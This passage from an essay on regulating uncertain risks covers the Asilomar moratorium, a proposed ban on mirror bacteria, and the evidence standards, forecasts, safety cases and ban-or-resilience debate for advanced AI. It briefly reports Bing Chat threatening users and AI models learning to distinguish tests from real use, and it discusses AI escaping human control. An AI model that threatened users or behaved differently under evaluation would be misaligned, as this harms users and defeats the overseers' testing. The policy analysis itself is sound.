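NIH turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in 1976. Some non-scientists wanted to judge the risk for themselves. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council called for a six-month halt to the experiments at Harvard and MIT that needed the two highest levels of containment. The council appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the work, with a few restrictions beyond those of NIH.

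In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it dangerous. In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. Talbot attributes part of the scientific support for these changes to risk-assessment experiments that NIH paid for.

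The historian Susan Wright has criticised those experiments. According to a column in Grist that draws on her work, the scientists who planned them discussed avoiding known pathogens for political reasons, although one admitted that using pathogens made more scientific sense. Somebody wanted "a slick New York Times kind of experiment". If Wright is right, the clean results deserve less weight, because the experiments would probably have come out clean whether or not the research was dangerous.

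Laboratory experience also provided evidence. By 1983 scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot reports that no one had demonstrated an actual hazard. If we treat one million clones as independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three in a million on the risk per clone. The bound applies only to the kinds of experiment that people did, under the precautions they took, so it provides little evidence about the experiments that Asilomar had put off limits.

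### Were the fears excessive?

Some participants at Asilomar already thought so. Watson called for ending the moratorium without the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that cautious advice would harden into law. Ephraim Anderson, who had studied epidemics of gut infections, asked that group's members to raise their hands if they had experience with microbes that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little.

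Anderson and a colleague had also brought experimental evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass its added genes to other gut bacteria. The working group's report included calculations on the subject, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. The experts at Falmouth accepted similar reasoning two years later, and NIH took another year and a half to relax its rules. The critics therefore have a good case that strict containment lasted longer than the evidence required, at least for work with K-12. Meanwhile, researchers had to compete for scarce high-containment laboratories.

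Others think the process worked, and The Scientist reports that people generally regard the meeting and its guidelines as a success. The full pause on the two kinds of experiment lasted about seven months. Most work then continued, and the authorities loosened the rules as they learned more. Governments also changed the Montreal Protocol as they learned more, though they tightened it. Fredrickson, who ran NIH when it issued the guidelines and so was not a neutral judge, thinks a fair verdict must ignore both the absence of accidents and the discoveries that followed, because nobody at Asilomar knew about either.

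It is right to judge the 1974 decision by what scientists knew at the time. A seven-month delay did little harm, and they could not yet say how a tumour virus would behave in a gut bacterium. That uncertainty is a weaker defence of the rules in 1978, when people knew much more. The lack of accidents also doesn't prove that containment prevented any, since NIH kept loosening the rules and still nobody found a hazard.

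### The case against mirror bacteria

Some biologists now want to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which no one can make yet. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. None exists, and evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

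In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, reasoned in several steps, and the evidence for them differs:

- *Immunity.* Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond poorly to reversed ones. Experiments support part of this. Mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. Extending these results from single proteins to a whole bacterium is an inference.
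- *Infection.* Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and the lining of the gut, and the immune system usually kills them. Mirror bacteria would probably get in the same way. If the body failed to clear them, they might multiply and kill their host.
- *Predators.* Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Adamala and colleagues are less certain about other predators, and about the antibiotics that competing microbes produce.
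- *Spread.* With few enemies, mirror bacteria might persist in soil and water and travel in animals, like an invasive species. This step rests on ecological reasoning, because nobody has released anything comparable.

Adamala and colleagues write that they cannot rule out that a mirror bacterium would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create such an organism themselves, so professional self-interest does not explain their warning. But scientists who remained unconvinced were unlikely to sign it, so the number of signatures does not measure agreement in the field.

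"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommends that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make one. It also recommends that funders refuse to support such work and that governments control some of its precursors. Research on individual mirror molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs, would continue.

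They do not think it is enough to use a bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory, the safeguard proposed at Asilomar. Laboratories have accidents, the organism might evolve to survive outside, and other people could copy the work without the safeguards. They also see little benefit in making mirror bacteria, because scientists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. In the two-stage example, raising the loss from 1,000 to a million while keeping the gain at 10 lowers the acceptable chance of danger from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Someone who doubts most of the steps in the argument can therefore still accept the recommendation.

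### Objections and proposals

One scientific objection is that reversed molecules could also handicap the bacterium. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. According to the Russian-language *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life") from kz24.news, British government science advisers have pointed out that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also hinder some ways of infecting ordinary cells.

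Both points lower the probability of the worst case. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge the problem with nutrients but think that many environments would contain some food without handedness. They add that even a bacterium limited to a few hosts and habitats could do irreversible harm. Researchers can partly study how much the handicaps would slow such a bacterium by using separate molecules.

Enforcement is also difficult. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* finds no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict and which to monitor. Overly broad rules could obstruct work on drugs and ordinary synthetic cells. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the 38, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. But the article that quotes him, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), reports that preventing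 it is proving harder than people might expect.

In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that self-replicating mirror cells could have catastrophic consequences, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the subject. RAND researchers proposed a US prevention strategy that would begin by seeking cooperation with China, but none of these steps imposes binding rules on laboratories.

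### What waiting could teach

The 1974 moratorium led to experiments that could answer the main question behind it. Researchers could put foreign DNA into a weakened bacterium in a sealed room, watch what happened and move to riskier work if the results were reassuring. They already knew a great deal about *E. coli*, and each experiment added less than one part in a thousand to its DNA.

Researchers can gather some evidence about mirror bacteria before deciding whether to create one. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system and developing ways to detect mirror organisms, without making any mirror bacterium or its key precursors. The danger would look smaller if immune cells destroyed mirror material efficiently, while the case for a ban would be stronger if they did not respond to it.

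Such studies could more easily justify a ban than justify lifting one. Suppose again that the chance of danger is 10 per cent, the possible gain is 10 and the possible loss is a million. A finding of no danger would make the project worthwhile only if the studies would miss a real danger less than once in 11,000 cases. Experiments on separate molecules are unlikely to be that reliable, because a living bacterium could multiply, evolve and meet thousands of other species.

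A contained trial of the whole organism would be more informative but would itself carry the risk. If the loss is a million, the trial's value falls from 6 to −993, and the trial is justified only if the chance of escape is below about one in 14,000. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises the RAND strategy, which warns that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible, and that there are few reliable warning signs before then.

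Arrow and Fisher's forest stays standing until its owner decides to log it, but more laboratories may become able to create a mirror bacterium as biology advances. A laboratory that broke the 1974 moratorium would have run one more experiment of uncertain risk. But if Adamala and colleagues are right, a single laboratory that created a mirror bacterium could make an irreversible choice for everyone, even if all the others waited.

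## The dispute over evidence standards for advanced AI

Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, so biologists can debate a ban before anyone depends on the product. By contrast, nearly a billion people already use general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of work, and developers keep releasing more capable versions. Governments have to choose rules for these systems before researchers know much about the harm that later ones could do.

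The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an *evidence dilemma* for governments. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. Acting too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious danger.

Evidence about advanced AI goes out of date. The trial of AI help for laboratory novices, for example, appeared in February 2026 but tested models from mid-2025. The evidence is also uneven. Researchers have documented many cases of AI-generated fraud but have little systematic data on how common or serious it is. For future dangers such as losing control of AI, they rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

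### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Some people want governments to base decisions on forecasts of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these forecasts are little more than guesses. They think a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for this risk.

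One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and defining "similar" differently might change the estimate by 20 per cent. Forecasters have tried to estimate the risk of extinction through AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

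Another way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to calculate it from a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

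A good record might be reason to trust forecasters who cannot explain their numbers, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can have good records even if they habitually exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters and a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. One forecaster always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Under the Brier score, which penalises the square of each error, the penalty for giving 1 per cent to something that does not happen is only 0.01², or 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

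Their conclusion that nobody can detect such exaggeration is too strong. Total scores are a poor way to detect it, but an examiner could look only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1 per cent. About half a per cent of those events would happen. Around 2,000 of these forecasts would usually be enough to reveal the exaggeration, and the series would contain that many after 200,000 events. But nobody has 2,000 settled forecasts about threats to civilisation, and someone good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting what AI will do.

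Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules raise the estimates by rewarding uncertain forecasters for reporting the average of their range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or 10 per cent should report about 5 per cent. But this is not a fault, because an official who compares expected losses needs that average.

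A reader of their essay also objected that AI risk has no baseline. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but companies make AI systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A forecast of AI catastrophe therefore already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. The threshold formula also requires an estimate of how much a particular law would reduce the risk, which such a forecast does not provide.

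### What the tournament found

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI and nuclear war forecast these risks, explained their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon, so the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

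The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 12 per cent or more.

Months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since no result would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were. The format may also have made it harder to change minds. One participant recalled that replies to written comments often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details.

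The experts were not a typical sample of their fields. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as "one in 1,000", instead of percentages. The two versions also gave different examples, which may explain part of the gap. One of the institute's staff thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament had not tested this.

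By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this result a probability of 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across this and three other AI tests, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

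If the four results were independent, they would together be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the same fact, that language models improved quickly, so they are much weaker evidence than that. They also concern how soon AI will become powerful, while most of the disagreement in the six-premise argument was about whether powerful AI would disempower humanity. A result such as a mathematics medal provides little evidence about that.

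Experts may also tend to expect fast progress in their own fields. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants who forecast well were no more or less worried about long-term dangers than those who forecast badly. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the record so far gives no reason to trust one side's estimate of extinction risk over the other's.

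Waiting may not help much either. In the later eight-week project, people sceptical of AI catastrophe and people concerned about it were about 20 percentage points apart on its probability. They expected the answer to one of their best questions for 2030 to narrow that gap by about one point.

### Precaution without a precise number

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) replies that governments do not need precise probabilities to act. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, imagines government scientists who warn that a new technology could do enormous harm but cannot say how likely that is. He thinks few people would want the government to ignore them. Governments already act on rough estimates when dealing with climate change and pandemics. For catastrophic risks that are more than trivial, he recommends maximin, which chooses the option whose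 worst outcome is least bad.

Tokson also thinks precedents can support an estimate of the risk. AI already beats people at chess and Go. One system was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it instead. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. He suggests using such cases to estimate the chances that AI will surpass people, that it will have the wrong goals and that it will destroy humanity, and then multiplying the results.

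These precedents make each step easier to believe, but deriving a probability from them takes a lot of judgement. Applying Tokson's rule also requires a rough probability estimate, because someone has to decide that the risk is more than trivial. He relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equally bad. The tournament's question was narrower, about extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert's answer was 3 per cent.

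Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is about legitimacy. They think the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", so anyone who wants restrictions must justify the estimates behind them. Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. The principle also does not justify all of Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusions. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but one of their readers pointed out that this is also a forecast, with no better set of past cases to support it than the estimates used to argue for restrictions.

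Some decisions can be justified even though the forecasts are unreliable. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion loss, safeguards costing $1 billion were worthwhile if the risk was above one in 5,000. The superforecasters' median is about one in 260. Suppose an official gives that figure only a one in ten chance of being right and assumes that the risk is otherwise zero. The average risk is still about one in 2,600, which is high enough to justify the safeguards but far too low to justify the $500 billion ban in the same example, which required a risk of one in 18.

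The tournament's participants made a similar distinction. Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent global dangers, both groups gave the largest share to preventing dangers from AI, although the superforecasters thought AI was very unlikely to cause extinction.

### Rules that produce evidence

In 2024 the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for AI policy based on evidence. They wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. That year Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. He too said regulation had to rest on empirical evidence.

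Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that a high standard of evidence can stop people from getting that evidence. Companies hold much of the information about AI and choose what to publish. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Companies also have a legal reason not to record dangers. Casper and colleagues quote lawyers' advice that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help someone sue the company.

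Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, for example, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because these produce the missing evidence.

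They list 15 such measures, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute that studies AI.

Casper and colleagues argue that process rules usually place little burden on developers. If a government required them to register any model above a certain size, the main harm would be some unnecessary paperwork. This argument is convincing for registration, but an outside assessment takes more time and staff. Several large developers had already promised to do risk assessments, however. Companies also fear that the information these rules produce will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded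 lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

By 2025, supporters of evidence-based policy were proposing many of the same measures. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety work, and collect reports of harm after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who may have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also recommends that governments set up reporting by leading developers.

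The remaining disagreement is about what to do until the evidence is available. A government that adopts all 15 measures will know more about the models companies are building, but it will still have to decide whether to let the companies continue. If the tournament is a guide, people with the same information may still disagree about that decision.

### Is AI like tobacco?

Casper and colleagues present three unsigned quotations from people who said the evidence did not yet justify action, and invite the reader to guess who was discussing AI. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from Fred Singer, who opposed climate action in 1990, and the third from members of Congress who opposed the Californian AI bill in 2024. Casper and colleagues warn that industries have repeatedly used this argument to delay regulation.

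The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. A company will ask for more proof even if its product is safe, so the request is little evidence of danger. Casper and colleagues' historical examples are tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change, all of which turned out to be real problems. Like the European study of early warnings, they leave out the false alarms.

The evidence on smoking was also stronger. By 1965 researchers had compared the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, and the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Someone who demanded more proof was rejecting strong evidence about people who were already ill. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI could end human control, so an honest sceptic can reasonably ask for more.

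The comparison is more useful as a warning about who produces the evidence. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 call for evidence-based policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. Such ties are a good reason to have someone independent check an argument, though they do not refute it.

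Tobacco companies denied that their products were dangerous, whereas the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly warned that their technology could cause human extinction. A company may have commercial reasons for such a warning, since it also advertises how powerful the product is, but it would struggle to argue afterwards that the danger is too far-fetched to investigate.

### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

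For some dangers, AI companies already act without proof of harm. In 2025 several released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July with ChatGPT agent. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model gave dangerous help.

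This standard reverses the usual burden of proof, which can change the decision when a study is small. In the trial of laboratory novices, people with AI help did no better than those without it, but the trial was too small to rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. This result would justify no safeguards under a rule that requires proof of harm, while a "cannot rule out" rule would keep them in place.

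Reducing the trial's margin of error from 7.5 percentage points to two would take about 14 times as many people, or more than 2,000. A developer that finds the safeguards too expensive therefore has a reason to pay for a larger study, whereas the opposite rule would give it a reason to keep its studies small.

The rule is sensible where the burden of safeguards is small compared with the possible harm. It would be a poor rule for deciding whether to stop AI development altogether, because no finite test can rule out every danger. It also works only if tests can find the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

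Safeguards are also less useful for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, because users can remove the safeguards more easily. The developer cannot recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous, so the case for testing it before release is stronger.

Many developers have written down what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger. People who disagree about whether or when a danger will appear can still agree on such an "if-then" plan. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, however, so the company that benefits from releasing a model usually also sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether to follow the plan.

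In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter recognise the role of the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a risk. Like the Rio Declaration, this wording rules out treating missing data as reassurance, but it does not specify how much precaution is enough.

### Arguing that a system is safe

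A stricter approach is to require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long used such arguments. A "cannot rule out" rule depends on whether tests have excluded one dangerous ability, whereas in a safety case the company has to explain why the whole system will be safe, including what happens if one of its protections fails. A regulator could require a safety case before a company releases a model, or before training if the model might do harm during training.

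Safety cases can become a formality. Barrett and colleagues warn that companies work under pressure to release systems quickly and increasingly use AI to write documents. A safety case may then read well even though nobody at the company understands it. They propose that the decision-maker should have to explain the argument, predict how the system will behave, challenge the reasoning and revise it when something changes. The decision-maker should also state what they do not understand and whether it matters.

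They tried this on a fictional company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI system to write some of the software. The exercise led them to change the safety argument and the design of the system. But they did not test whether their questions could distinguish managers who understand a safety case from those who have only read it. They also note that the robot company would need a safety case for the AI model itself, which leading developers do not make available to customers.

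Even a well-understood safety case can contain a mistake, as the collider reports did. If a regulator is 95 per cent confident in the argument that a model cannot escape human control, how much the remaining doubt matters depends on what would happen if the argument failed. Failure may mean a few days of repairs if the model is a coding assistant that people can switch off, but 5 per cent doubt would be far too much for a system that could defeat every attempt to stop it.

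### Prohibition or resilience

Some people want to put the whole burden of proof on developers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call for an international treaty that would restrict and monitor powerful AI chips, with states ready to use force against anyone who broke it.

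For Yudkowsky and Soares, a false alarm would cost humanity the benefits of superintelligence for some years, while a missed danger would kill everyone. Suppose that a ban delayed medical advances that would have saved 20 million lives, and halved the risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, it would save more lives than it cost if the risk was above

20 million / (0.5 × 8 billion) = 1/200

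The tournament's median superforecaster gave a probability of 0.38 per cent, slightly below this threshold, and its median AI expert gave 3 per cent, well above it. On these invented figures, the decision about a ban therefore depends on unreliable forecasts that hardly matter for cheap safeguards. Counting future generations would lower the threshold, and a war over enforcement would raise it. If restrictions increase the risk of extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, no estimate of that risk, however high, would justify them.

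The statement's condition for lifting the ban may also be hard to meet. Scientists could study smaller systems and improve their theories, but they could not observe a superintelligence before building one. If consensus required observing one, the ban would be permanent.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the opposite policy in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because firms and public services take a long time to adopt new methods. That would leave time to notice failures and correct them. They therefore recommend *resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They think false alarms can do serious harm, because a ban that only a few governments and companies could enforce would concentrate control of AI among them and leave society depending on them not to make a serious mistake.

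Many resilience measures are useful whichever side is right. Better protection for hospitals' computers would help against human hackers even if AI never became very dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats as resilience measures, since other safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents.

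Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. The reader who noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast of their own asked whether policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Resilience passes that test for accidents and attacks that people survive. It fails if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first superintelligence to escape control would leave nobody alive to recover. Someone who rejects a ban in favour of resilience is therefore also forecasting that the serious failures will come gradually enough for people to learn from them.
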